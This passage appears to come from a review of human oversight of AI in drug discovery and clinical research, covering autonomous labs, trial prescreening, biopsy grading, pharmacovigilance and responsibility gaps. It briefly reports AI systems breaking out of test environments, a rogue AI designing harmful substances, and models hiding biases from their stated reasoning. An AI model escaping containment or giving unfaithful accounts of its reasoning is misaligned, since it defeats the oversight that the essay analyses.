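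The three authors work for Insilico and the drug company Eli Lilly, and Zhavoronkov founded and runs Insilico. Their commercial interest in the proposal makes their concessions more credible. They accept that accountability, safety assurance and legal responsibility cannot pass to AI systems, and that language models are still poor at detecting their own mistakes. At least in the near term, they want people to be able to evaluate, pause, modify or veto AI decisions, especially where patients are affected. They also want every output to carry a machine-readable record of the software, data and reasoning behind it. They expect regulators to want evidence that each step works by itself before any product of such a pipeline reaches patients.

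These concessions are hard to reconcile with the goal of minimal human interaction. Someone who has not been involved in a programme for months will seldom know enough to veto anything. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that person would have formal authority without real authority. Reading the records would help, if somebody had time, but that is also human interaction and brings back some of the delay. The proposal would be more consistent if it said which few decisions a well-informed person should make. Zhavoronkov and colleagues do suggest human checkpoints where a programme moves on to patients or regulators, but that leaves the choice of target and molecule to the agents.

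Cong would divide the work differently. Cong thinks the self-driving laboratory is a bad idea and that people should frame the objectives, set the constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI carries out the experiments. Cong compares this to a self-driving car whose passenger only chooses the destination. The comparison makes drug discovery seem simpler than it is, because a passenger can see on arrival whether the car has gone to the right place, while a research team may need years to find out and often changes its goal because of something it noticed along the way. Cong's list allows for this by leaving the interpretation of results to people.

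### How autonomous are the autonomous laboratories?

Two early systems, Coscientist and ChemCrow, showed in 2023 and 2024 that a language model could plan a chemical synthesis from a plain-language request and have laboratory equipment carry it out. Later systems cover more of the cycle. The table shows what Zhavoronkov and colleagues report about two systems from 2025 and an older robotic chemist.

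| System | What the software and machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| ChemAgents (2025) | Reviewed the literature, designed experiments, ran them with robots and analysed the results | Fixed the goal beforehand and wrote detailed instructions |
| Google's Co-Scientist (2025) | Proposed hypotheses and planned experiments; researchers used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis | Supplied the research question and arranged the laboratory work, since the system had no direct link to synthesis equipment |
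| Synbot (2023) | Worked out how to make a compound, made it with robots and changed the plan as results came in | Chose the compound |

A person chose the goal in each case. ChemAgents was arguably the most autonomous, because it went through all four steps of the cycle, but it needed detailed instructions, so people had done part of the design before it started. People also chose which molecule Synbot would make, though it had a great deal of freedom in how to make it.

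In 2025, Insilico's researchers reported that blocking TNIK, a protein the company had been working on since 2019, reduced several signs of ageing in cells at its automated laboratory. Zhavoronkov and colleagues call the company's facilities autonomous, but they do not explain who chose the compounds or who judged the results. People decided how much to claim for the finding, and in its July statement the company cautioned that the results do not establish rentosertib as an anti-ageing therapy.

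The same information is missing for the systems in the table. Zhavoronkov and colleagues do not mention who stocked the reagents, who threw out failed runs or who decided that an experiment had succeeded. Whether people do those jobs affects how much autonomy a laboratory can claim. If a researcher discards every run in which the robot spilled something, without reporting them, the system will look more reliable than it is, and those failures will show up in the results if a company later removes the researcher.

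The equipment restricts the choices too. Zhavoronkov and colleagues reported in February 2026 that laboratory robots that make small molecules could not handle many ordinary difficulties, such as reagents that react with air or moisture, very low temperatures, and sticky intermediate products. Antibodies and cell therapies were mostly out of reach. A closed loop that has to make its own compounds will therefore favour those its robots can make, so whoever bought the robots has ruled out some drugs, probably without meaning to.

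### Do later tests make early automation safe?

A common-sense reply to worries about automating drug discovery is that a bad early choice wastes some money, but later tests catch it. No patient takes a compound until it has passed laboratory and animal tests and a regulator and an ethics committee have reviewed the evidence.

Experiments can catch some errors made by automated designers. Ventura describes EvoBind2, a program that designs peptides to bind to a given protein. Its designs scored well on the computer, but only some bound detectably when researchers measured the binding. The test was fairly quick and didn't depend on the program's own predictions. An automated designer that is often wrong can still be useful if researchers test every design this way.

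Each test measures only one thing, however. If a team picks a protein that does not drive the disease, its chemists can still make a molecule that binds the protein tightly, dissolves well and does no harm to animals or healthy volunteers. The mistake shows only when patients take the drug and fail to improve. PandaOmics proposed rentosertib's target, TNIK, in 2019, and the phase III trial cannot finish before late 2027, because even the first patient has a year of treatment to complete. If TNIK turns out to be the wrong target, 320 people with a disease that kills within a few years will have spent a year in a trial that could not help them, when some might have joined a different one.

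People also choose wrong targets. Niazi cites a figure of one approved drug for every 5,000 compounds discovered, and nearly all of those failures came from traditional methods. If software chose better than people, automation would reduce the number of wasted trials, which would be a strong reason to allow it. There is still too little evidence to tell whether it does. Exscientia's DSP-1181, one of the best-known compounds from AI-assisted design, had a favourable safety profile in phase I, but its development stopped there. Neither one abandoned compound nor one promising result in 71 patients proves much. Comparing the phase II and III failure rates of AI-designed and traditionally discovered drugs would settle the matter, but few AI-designed drugs have got that far.

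Errors can also pass from one stage to the next, which Zhavoronkov and colleagues call cascading errors. If a program predicts the shape of a protein and gets the binding pocket slightly wrong, the generator will design molecules to fit the wrong pocket. A docking program, which estimates how well a molecule fits, will then score them highly because it uses the same wrong pocket. Those scores are no more reliable than the first prediction. Even when errors are independent, the chance that every step is right falls with each added step. If five steps are each right 90% of the time, all five will be right only 59% of the time.

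As safeguards, Zhavoronkov and colleagues propose that agents check one another's work and vote, pass on confidence estimates, and go back a step when results conflict. Voting only helps if the agents make different mistakes, and agents that share training data or a predicted protein structure may well make the same ones. A physical measurement is a better check because it adds new information, as the batch sampling did in the FDA's vial example. So the claim that later tests catch early errors holds better for a programme that goes to the laboratory often than for a long chain of computation with one experiment at the end.

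Later tests also cannot recover good options that software discards. If automation produces many more candidates, the people who check them may not keep up.

Niazi notes that people could misuse drug discovery AI to design biochemical weapons. Later tests such as clinical trials can't prevent this harm, because a toxic substance is dangerous as soon as it exists. Cong considers the risk from a rogue AI relatively low, because it would need a human accomplice to make and release anything. Cong also points to manufacturing rules, inspections and quality controls as safeguards.

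That reassurance depends on a person making the molecule, which is the step a prompt-to-drug system is meant to automate. If one controller both designs a molecule and directs the robots that make it, no human accomplice is needed for that step. Cong acknowledges that developers are already connecting AI to laboratories. The manufacturing rules are mainly meant to protect people who take medicines, and offer much less protection against the first small batch in a research laboratory.

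Cong recommends adding a line to an AI system's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is sensible and easy to do, but it relies on the system to follow the instruction, and Cong refers to recent cases in which AI systems broke out of their test environments. A control outside the software would be safer, such as a synthesis machine that cannot start on a new compound until a chemist has checked the structure and approved it. In an automated laboratory, this would add a short delay to each batch, which is acceptable if the chemist checks each structure properly.

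## Which clinical research decisions does AI share, and does the human add accuracy?

A drug discovery team can often run an experiment to check its software's choices, but a trial site rarely can, because it learns nothing more about the patients it never invited. Researchers have tried to address this by testing software on old patient records or tissue slides for which experts have already agreed on the right answers. If they test the software alone, people alone and the two together, they can see whether the person makes the software's decisions more accurate or just approves them.

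Software now shares three kinds of decision in clinical research: which patients to consider for a trial, how to score the tissue samples that show whether a drug worked, and how to handle reports of side effects. The evidence on people and AI working together is best for decisions about which patients to consider.

### Two coordinators and 355 patients

Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, co-led a randomised trial of prescreening that *Nature Communications* published in February 2026. It used de-identified records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer from community oncology practices. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Assessing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Augmented Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, a copy of the study's registry entry, describes three arms. In the first, a research coordinator read the record unaided. In the second, the coordinator also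 had facts that a program called Mendel AI had extracted from the record, and a ranking of the patients most likely to qualify. In the third, the program worked alone. The researchers expected assisted staff to be faster than unaided staff and at least as accurate.

*Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, an interim report on the first 74 patients, describes the method in more detail. Two coordinators read all the records, which the researchers randomly assigned in blocks of 20, with or without the program's annotations. For each patient, the coordinators filled in 13 items, including the type and stage of the cancer, earlier drug treatment, and biomarkers (molecular features of a tumour that help determine which drugs might work). Two or three clinicians, who did not know which arm a record belonged to, determined the correct answers. An item counted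 as correct only if it matched the clinicians' answer exactly, according to Syfrah's *NCT06561217* (2024), another copy of the registry entry.

*How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* (Parikh) reports 76% accuracy for AI-assisted staff and 71% for unaided staff. *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg) reports almost the same figures, 76.1% and 71.5%, from an earlier conference analysis. In the interim analysis, the program alone scored 63.5%, below both unaided staff (76.7%) and assisted staff (78.7%). Adding a person to the program therefore raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points at that stage, compared with only two points from giving staff the program.

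A gain of five percentage points on 13 items is about two-thirds of an item per patient, and assisted staff still got roughly three items wrong. Because answers had to match exactly, some of those errors were probably too small to change whether the patient qualified, which also makes it hard to convert the gain into a number of additional patients. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* quotes Parikh's estimate that a busy cancer centre could screen 10 to 20 more patients a week and offer a trial to at least one more patient a day. This estimate may be right, but the trial measured the accuracy of items and did not invite anyone to join a study.

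The time saving disappeared between the interim and final analyses. Among the first 74 patients, the median review took 34.1 minutes with the program and 43.9 without, and the gain in overall accuracy was too small to rule out chance. In the final analysis, staff were more accurate with the program but took about 37 minutes per record either way. Parikh attributes this to staff spending less time finding information and more time checking what the program had found. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* still cites the earlier result, from a randomised study by Guido, one of Parikh's co-authors, and others, as showing that human-AI teams matched manual accuracy and took substantially less time. A hospital that buys such software mainly to save staff time might not get that saving.

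The accuracy gain also calls for caution because the trial, though it covered many records, had only two coordinators, and a third might have trusted the program much more or much less. Mendel, which makes the program, paid for the study. According to the university's release, the company had no role in the design, data collection, analysis or interpretation. However, in the disclosures for the conference abstract by Parikh, Kolla and colleagues, *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening*, Parikh lists stock in Mendel and consulting work for it. The researchers also registered the study a month after finishing it, but they evidently didn't rewrite their hypotheses to suit the data, since their registered prediction of faster review was wrong.

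### Where assistance made staff worse

The five-point average combines large gains on some items with a loss on at least one. Staff read biomarkers correctly 91% of the time with the program's help and 81% without it, and the program also helped them read tumour stage more accurately. But it made them less accurate on ECOG performance status, a scale from 0 to 5 for how far illness limits a patient's daily life. Many cancer trials admit only patients with low scores, which mean little or no restriction. The invented hospital's phase I trial has this criterion, so the program might have made its coordinator worse at applying it.

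Parikh attributes losses of this kind to automation bias. Where the program was badly wrong, staff who used it performed worse than staff who didn't. A likely reason for the difference between items is that a laboratory report states a biomarker in fairly standard words, whereas performance status is a doctor's impression that a reader may have to infer from remarks about walking or work.

Staff also made the opposite mistake. When the program was right but staff were sceptical, assisted staff did worse than the program alone, which Parikh calls confirmation bias. A human reviewer improves accuracy only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Telling staff to be more sceptical would reduce the first mistake but increase this one.

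A hospital could respond by showing the program's answer for biomarkers straight away, but hiding its answer for performance status until the coordinator had recorded one. To decide which answers to hide, it would have to test the program on local records with an answer key, because a different program would have different weak points and the coordinator's screen doesn't show which answers are reliable.

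*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the team outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case on to the other. Parikh's coordinators had the record and the program's list together, and overall they outperformed both people working alone and the program alone.

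### Letting the program choose which cases people see

Parikh's coordinators read every record. *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues, 2025) describes MSK-MATCH, a system that prescreens patients for breast cancer trials at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It resolved 61.9% of cases by itself, acting as an automated decision-maker, and served as decision support for the other 38.1%, which it sent to people. In Kern's TrialTriage, by contrast, the investigator is asked to approve the clear cases too.

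Hospitals usually divide cases like this by confidence. The program estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and the hospital chooses a threshold, say 95%. The hospital accepts answers above the threshold without review, and a person reviews the rest. A higher threshold gives staff more to read but lets fewer unreviewed errors through.

This works only if the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers marked "95% confident" are correct. A program that doesn't recognise one of the names for a disease can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and then the threshold does not help.

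Even with good calibration, a high accuracy figure can hide many wrong exclusions, because most patients do not qualify for any given trial. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, of whom 50 qualify. The program settles 619 cases by itself, excluding 580 patients and accepting 39. If 98% of the exclusions are correct, the hospital could truthfully report that its automatic decisions were 98% accurate, even though the program wrongly excluded about 12 patients, nearly a quarter of those who qualified. Apart from the 61.9% of cases settled automatically, these numbers are invented.

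Published averages show a similar gap. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* pools results from studies where AI picked out eligibility criteria from patient records. Overall accuracy was 93%, but sensitivity was only 80%, meaning the AI missed a fifth of what it should have found.

A hospital can reduce wrong exclusions by requiring more confidence to exclude a patient than to include one. This will produce more wrong inclusions, but later screening will catch most of them. Liu, Gong and colleagues took roughly this approach in *Improving Identification and Enrollment in HR+/HER2− Breast Cancer Trials*. They relaxed the algorithm's criteria to minimize missed patients and had experts check the resulting longer list. The drawback is that the program saves less time, because most of the savings come from exclusions, which make up 580 of the 619 cases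 it settled in the example.

A wrongly excluded patient loses the chance to join the trial and usually never finds out, and the trial loses a participant. The hospital, which sets the threshold, saves the coordinator's time whether or not the exclusion was correct, so it has a financial reason to set the threshold too low. Choosing the threshold is still a human decision, even though it concerns error rates rather than a particular patient. The investigator should therefore make it based on the expected number of missed patients, rather than accept the vendor's default.

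### Two searches for the same patient

In a third arrangement, people and software search separately and then compare lists. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, tested this with TrialGPT 2.0, a US National Institutes of Health system that looks for trials suited to a given patient. It rates each trial as highly recommended, a possible match or a low fit, and lists the reasons for and against it and any missing information.

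Fang and colleagues distinguish eligibility from recommendation. A patient may be eligible for many trials, but a doctor might recommend only a few, because some are purely diagnostic, offer little benefit over standard care or conflict with the patient's treatment plan. Each hospital therefore gives TrialGPT 2.0 a written policy on which trials to favour. The policy lets people exercise control in advance, much as a chemist does by choosing a scoring function.

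From February to July 2026, a tumour board at the University of Illinois Cancer Center, a group of specialists who discuss individual cancer cases, used the system. For each of 27 patients, the software and the clinicians searched for trials independently, using the same information. The board then reviewed both lists and made the final recommendations. The software had found 69% of the recommended trials when the clinicians' routine search had missed them. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose by 90.9%, which must mean a rise from 11 to 21, given that there were 27 patients.

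That is a big improvement for the patients concerned, although 27 is a small number. It also shows how much a careful manual search can miss, which is not surprising with 1,871 trials on the local list.

The separate search also protected the board against the software's omissions. When a list has more than 1,500 trials, TrialGPT 2.0 first cuts it to a shortlist and assesses only the trials that remain. At Illinois, this meant it discarded trials without showing them to the board, as the removal version of the hospital's software did with patients. Clinicians can find a discarded trial only if they search for themselves. A board that gets most of its recommendations from the software may be tempted to stop doing its own search, and it would then have no way to notice what the software leaves out.

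Fang and colleagues also tested the system on 288 past cases from five settings. Its ten highest-ranked trials included at least one that clinicians recommended in about 91% of cases. In most of those settings, however, clinicians judged only trials the software had ranked highly, so the figure shows that the lists were useful but is little guide to which good trials they missed.

Clinicians' screening time fell by 55.0%, in sharp contrast with Parikh's result. The difference in tasks may explain this, because Parikh's coordinators had to fill in 13 items exactly, which takes careful reading however good the software is. Wójcik and colleagues cite a user study in which the original TrialGPT reduced screening time by 42.6%, but they caution that nobody had yet shown such gains in routine work at trial sites. The Illinois results partly fill that gap for the quality of recommendations, but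 not for time, because the clinicians there still did their own search.

### Scoring liver biopsies

Trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and leads to inflammation and scarring, rely on biopsies. A pathologist examines a small piece of liver under a microscope and grades the fat (steatosis), inflammation, swelling of damaged cells (ballooning) and scarring (fibrosis). Researchers use these grades to help decide who may enter the trial and, later, whether the treatment worked.

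Pathologists often disagree about these grades. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two readings agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. If two readers agree on 82% of slides and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review, gives a κ of 0.63 for agreement between experts on steatosis, and 0.72 for pathologists grading the same slides twice.

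Disagreement like this can hide a drug's effect. If some patients who improved get a grade that is too high, and some who didn't get one that is too low, the treated group and the placebo group will look more alike than they are.

AIM-NASH is a program that grades these biopsies. Some researchers call it AIM-MASH, since NASH is now called MASH. According to *Digital Pathology Tailored for Assessment of Liver Biopsies*, programs of this kind learn from digital images on which pathologists have marked features. The software learns to outline those features and to ignore faults such as bad staining, and further models turn the outlines into grades.

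The program's development study, *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, reports that the program gave the same grades every time it read the same slide (κ = 1). This consistency is an advantage over a person, but a program that repeated the same mistake every time would also score 1, so accuracy needs a separate test. The program agreed with the consensus of expert pathologists about as often as an average pathologist did (82% vs. 81% on the standard MASH scores and 97% vs. 96% on fibrosis). *Digital Pathology Tailored for Assessment of Liver Biopsies* describes the program's performance as higher than that of expert pathologists, which seems too generous given those figures.

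A larger validation tested pathologists using the program on more than 1,400 biopsies from four international trials, with 13,000 independent readings. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, assisted readings were more accurate than manual ones for inflammation, ballooning and two combined measures that trials use. For steatosis and fibrosis, they were non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The program brought individual pathologists closer to the expert consensus, especially on ballooning, which is hard to grade.

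These comparisons measure how much the program adds to a pathologist, but measuring how much the pathologist adds to the program would require comparing assisted readings with the program's own. If pathologists simply accepted the program's grades, their readings would also move closer to the consensus, and the study would look just as successful. The pathologist would then add little on ordinary slides but might still be essential on unusual ones, such as a slide with a staining fault that the program missed. Those few cases would barely change an average over thousands of readings.

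The consensus of a panel of pathologists is also an imperfect standard, because a program that detected something real that the panel had missed would be scored as wrong. Patients' later outcomes are a better standard. In the development study, the program's continuous scores, which are finer than the usual grades, predicted how long patients with advanced fibrosis would go without their disease progressing.

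Researchers have also used the program to reread biopsies from completed drug trials, and in some cases its readings showed significant treatment effects that manual readings had not. One would expect this if the program reads biopsies more consistently than people do. But re-analysing old trials gives researchers many chances to find an effect by luck, so a trial that specified the program's score as its outcome measure in advance would be more convincing.

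The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA have both qualified AIM-NASH, which means they accept it for a stated context of use and companies do not have to justify it from the beginning in every trial. The program assists a pathologist, who remains responsible for the reading. This cautious arrangement suits the evidence, most of which concerns pathologists using the program.

### Reports of side effects

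Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm, in trials and after approval. A report may begin as a doctor's letter or a patient's phone call. Staff identify the patient, the drug and the event, translate the description into standard terms, check for duplicates, and judge whether the case is serious and whether the drug could have caused it. Later, analysts search the accumulated reports for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new side effect.

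AI is now involved at both ends of this process. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) set up a working group on the subject in 2022. In the minutes of its June 2025 meeting, CIOMS (2025) says AI is already reshaping the processing of individual reports and the detection of signals. Examples in *CIOMS WG XIV*, EMA's slides on the group's work, include generative AI that searches a large store of safety documents and summarises them for the people evaluating a drug. Another is AI that helps to diagnose and predict retinal damage from the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine.

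The group's final report, CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), came out in December. Under its principles, both safeguards and human oversight should match the risk of each use. The oversight may be in-the-loop, on-the-loop or in-command. The group also expects AI systems to be valid, robust and transparent.

The group uses the terms for oversight somewhat loosely. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes it as defining human-on-the-loop as a machine that decides autonomously "or otherwise returns a result that is checked by a human". The second half would include a check made before the result takes effect, which is a human-in-the-loop arrangement.

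A company that followed the advice would choose the oversight for each step separately. Software could suggest standard terms for a headache with only occasional checks, since a mistake would do little damage. A person should judge whether a drug caused a death, because that requires a medical judgement about the individual case. People should also decide whether to issue a warning, since the company and the regulator have to weigh it against the drug's benefits.

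Removing duplicates is riskier than it looks. Safety analysts often compare how common an event is among reports for one drug and among reports for all other drugs. Suppose that 6 of 200 reports about a drug mention liver failure (3%), compared with 1% for other drugs. The ratio is 3, and a common rule of thumb treats 2 or more as worth investigating. If software mistakes three of the six for duplicates and deletes them, 3 of 197 reports remain, or 1.5%, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. An analyst who looks only at the ratios sees nothing unusual. (The numbers are invented.)

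When software removes suspected duplicate reports, the later human check covers only the reports it kept, as happens when a program removes patients from a list. It would be safer to keep suspected duplicates on file, linked to the original report, and to have a person confirm any deletion that involves a serious event. This requires enough experienced staff, but according to RAPS, the CIOMS group expects companies to rely less on teams of pharmacovigilance professionals as automation spreads.

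### What old records cannot show

Parikh's trial and the MASH validation could check accuracy against an answer key, but each key came from the same material that the people and programs read. If a doctor never recorded that a patient had become too weak to walk far, the clinicians who set the key could not know it either. A program can therefore match the key and still be wrong about the patient.

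Staff reviewing old records also don't face the pressure of a working clinic. Parikh suggests that the time staff spent checking may have helped prevent over-reliance on the program. But at 37 minutes per record, the ten records that the invented hospital's coordinator reads in an afternoon would take more than six hours. A real coordinator would have to check less carefully, and the gain in accuracy might shrink or become a loss.

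Old records also cannot show whether better prescreening leads to more patients in trials. Liu and colleagues found that better identification of breast cancer patients did not proportionally increase consent or enrolment, since patients still have to be willing and able to take part. Researchers have also used AI to interpret imaging reports and find cancer patients whose treatment was about to change, but enrolment in treatment trials did not rise.

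Better results came from a heart failure trial in which researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to manual or AI-assisted screening. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, reports that AI substantially sped up screening and enrolment. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports higher rates of eligibility determination and enrolment than with manual screening. Faster screening probably helps most where a shortage of staff time keeps patients out of trials, and less where patients decline or live too far away.

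The Memorial Sloan Kettering team designed a similar test of MSK-MATCH, to begin in January 2026. Doctors who treat breast cancer with radiation alternate each month between the AI-assisted workflow and their usual practice. The study is planned to include 2,500 visits by new patients, enough to detect a difference of about 1.6 percentage points in its main measure, the share of patients who join a treatment trial within 60 days.

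Even a clear increase would not show whether the coordinator who checks the uncertain cases makes the system more accurate, because the AI-assisted months always combine the program with the coordinator. To find out, the researchers could record the program's answer before the coordinator sees each uncertain case, and have experts judge whether the program or the coordinator was right. They would also need to review the records of a random sample of patients the program excluded by itself, since enrolment figures cannot show how many of those patients should have been invited.

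## Why should a person answer for the decision?

In the prescreening trial that Parikh co-led, coordinators corrected many of the program's mistakes, which is a good reason to keep coordinators in the process. But this reason would disappear if a later program did better alone than with a coordinator. Many people would still want an investigator to decide, and they would need arguments that hold even when the software is more accurate than a person.

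### What researchers say

For *Researchers' perceptions of automating scientific research*, Douglas (2025) interviewed 18 researchers at Australia's national science agency, where Douglas also works, and analysed 16 of the interviews. Their fields included synthetic biology, materials science and conservation planning. They gave reasons for keeping a human in the loop. One engineer thought that someone running an experiment by hand might notice a small change that a robot would miss. Another was unwilling to automate data analysis. A conservation researcher said there are always "competing objectives and things that are not in the model". Five of the 16 said that automation does not change a researcher's responsibilities.

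Most of these reasons are doubts about reliability, which better software could remove. The interviews also ended in May 2023, before the researchers had much experience of large language models. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, use such models to explore literature and develop research questions. Nine thought AI could not bear responsibility for core judgements, such as whether a claim is correct. That objection would apply even to a perfect program. But few people in either study worked in biomedicine, and researchers have an obvious motive to keep the interesting judgements for themselves.

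### Somebody has to bear the consequences

One argument is that a decision that could injure people should rest with someone who has something to lose by getting it wrong, and a program has nothing to lose. A patient can sue a hospital, and a regulator can take away a doctor's licence. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) makes the same point about research, arguing that reputation, sanctions and career consequences restrain human scientists even when their explanations are imperfect, but do not restrain AI agents. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, cite the related view that assigning responsibility gives people an incentive to make sure results are correct.

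However, a company also has something to lose, so the argument does not show that a person must answer for each decision. Blaming individuals can also make decisions worse. A coordinator who fears blame will exclude anyone whose eligibility is in doubt, because wrong exclusions rarely come to light.

The reply is that organisations act through people, and a fine changes little if each department can blame another. Hayes-Mota describes this pattern in drug companies in *AI And Drug Development Decisions*. The chief data officer says an AI-selected target is the responsibility of the chief scientific officer. The chief scientific officer points to the model's developers, who say that they only built a tool and that scientists make the decisions. Hayes-Mota names no company, but the pattern is plausible. The argument shows that some identifiable party must answer for the decision, but not whether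 that party answers for each case or for the whole system.

### Participants agreed to be in somebody's care

People who join a trial accept risks partly to benefit future patients, on the understanding that a doctor with a duty of care to them has judged those risks acceptable for them. A program has no such duty, so its approval does not meet the terms of their consent.

Bernasconi, Avakyan and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Processing in Clinical Research Recruitment*, interviewed six experts, none of them patients. A representative of the ethics committees objected that automated screening happens "behind the back of participants" and breaks the trust that consent depends on. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about documents written for trial patients, found that trust was lowest when AI worked without human involvement. The survey is only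 indirect evidence, because writing a summary is very different from judging a medical risk.

One objection is that a doctor who cares about the patient should use a program if it judges eligibility better than the investigator. A clinical researcher whom Bernasconi and colleagues interviewed also thought AI was fairer because it has no sympathies towards particular people. Patients could also consent to this if they were told that software makes the decision.

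Defenders can reply that care involves more than an accurate decision. A participant may want to ask why the risk is acceptable in their case, and to have someone notice when they are frightened or confused. This is a strong reason to have a doctor approve enrolment and discuss consent. It is a weaker reason to have a person do the prescreening, when patients have not yet agreed to anything. The hospital could also address much of the complaint about secrecy at that stage by telling patients about the software.

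### Data do not settle which risks are acceptable

Trial data can help estimate how many people a drug will injure, but cannot show how many injuries are worth a given chance of benefit. Somebody has to make that judgement and justify it to the people affected.

Such judgements are easy to overlook once they are inside a program. The philosopher Andreas Matthias discusses software that checks biopsy images for lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. That was probably the right choice, but it meant that more healthy people would hear that they had cancer. In Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, the engineer Ali Etemad explains that a developer can make a system fairer by penalising the group for which it works best until it works equally badly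 for everyone, a result that hardly anyone wants. Optimisation alone cannot determine how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

However, people can make these choices in advance. A hospital can set the confidence threshold for excluding patients, or write a policy on which trials to favour, as the hospitals using TrialGPT 2.0 do. The software will then apply the policy more consistently than a tired doctor would.

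Rules written in advance work for conflicts that people foresee. Suppose a patient meets every criterion for a trial of a drug that can cause sudden bleeding, but lives alone and three hours from the hospital. If the protocol doesn't mention living arrangements, a program that applies it will mark the patient as eligible. The argument therefore supports having people decide how to balance the possible errors and handle cases the rules don't fit. It gives little reason for a person to approve every ordinary case as well.

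### Somebody has to be able to defend the result

Scientists test one another's claims by asking questions, and a claim is worth more if somebody can answer them. An AI agent will answer, but its answer may not match how it reached the result. Lotz and Wenzel cite research in which language models followed social biases without mentioning those biases in their stated reasoning. In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) worry that researchers will remain responsible for AI-generated work while losing intellectual ownership of it, and may stop understanding the science.

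But people are also poor at explaining where their ideas come from, and doctors use some treatments without fully understanding how they work. A result is usually justified by the test it passed. A person can defend the rentosertib trial without knowing exactly why PandaOmics ranked TNIK first.

Douglas distinguishes robots that follow a researcher's protocol from opaque models that make recommendations. The researcher understands the robot's experiment as well as before, but may be unable to tell whether a model's surprising recommendation is correct. A person therefore needs to understand how the recommendation is tested, and needs to understand the model too if no independent test exists.

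Some developers already assign people this role. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), which presents an AI agent for early drug discovery, describes a future in which a human verifier assesses whether the results support the conclusions. But Lotz and Wenzel point out that someone who has never designed an analysis cannot judge whether an agent is doing it correctly. Companies that want competent verifiers will therefore have to let junior researchers do some work that software could do faster.

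### The responsibility gap

Suppose an opaque system contributes to an injury. The doctor could not have known that the output was wrong, and the developers could not have predicted it. Blaming either seems unfair, and blaming the program is pointless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a problem first stated in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004).

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as its operating manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

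Machines that learn disrupt this division. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct a mistake, but the designer of a neural network can only infer what it has learned by testing it. A system that keeps learning in use may also change after the test. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

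An expert could check each output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this for the lung cancer program because its developers built it for places without an expert. Matthias also says that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a program can make the person who checks it more accurate even if it saves no time, as in Parikh's trial.

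Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, considers cases in which a person still makes the final decision, such as a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis, and separates being to blame from owing an explanation. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation and an apology, because he caused the harm and had a duty to avoid hitting people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected there owes neither, on this view, because there was no duty to guard against breaking vases.

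A doctor who relies on a wrong AI diagnosis is like the lorry driver. She has a duty to prevent harm to the patient, and her decision to use the program helped to cause it. She must therefore answer for that decision by explaining it, even if nobody is to blame for the harm. Her explanation may clear her, for instance if the program makes fewer mistakes than she does.

Giubilini presents this as what people must mean if they deny there is a gap, but doesn't try to settle whether there is one. Some philosophers reply that a better average does not prove the care was good enough. They want clinicians, developers and others to take on the responsibility together.

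The distinction between blame and explanation seems right, but it helps only where a person makes the decision. It covers all 300 patients in the listing version of the invented hospital's software, but not the 260 whom the removal version deletes, because no doctor decided to exclude them. Giubilini thinks similar points may apply to a health system that uses an automated decision-maker, but says this needs further analysis.

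### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people tend to blame the person closest to an accident, even if that person had little control over the system. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

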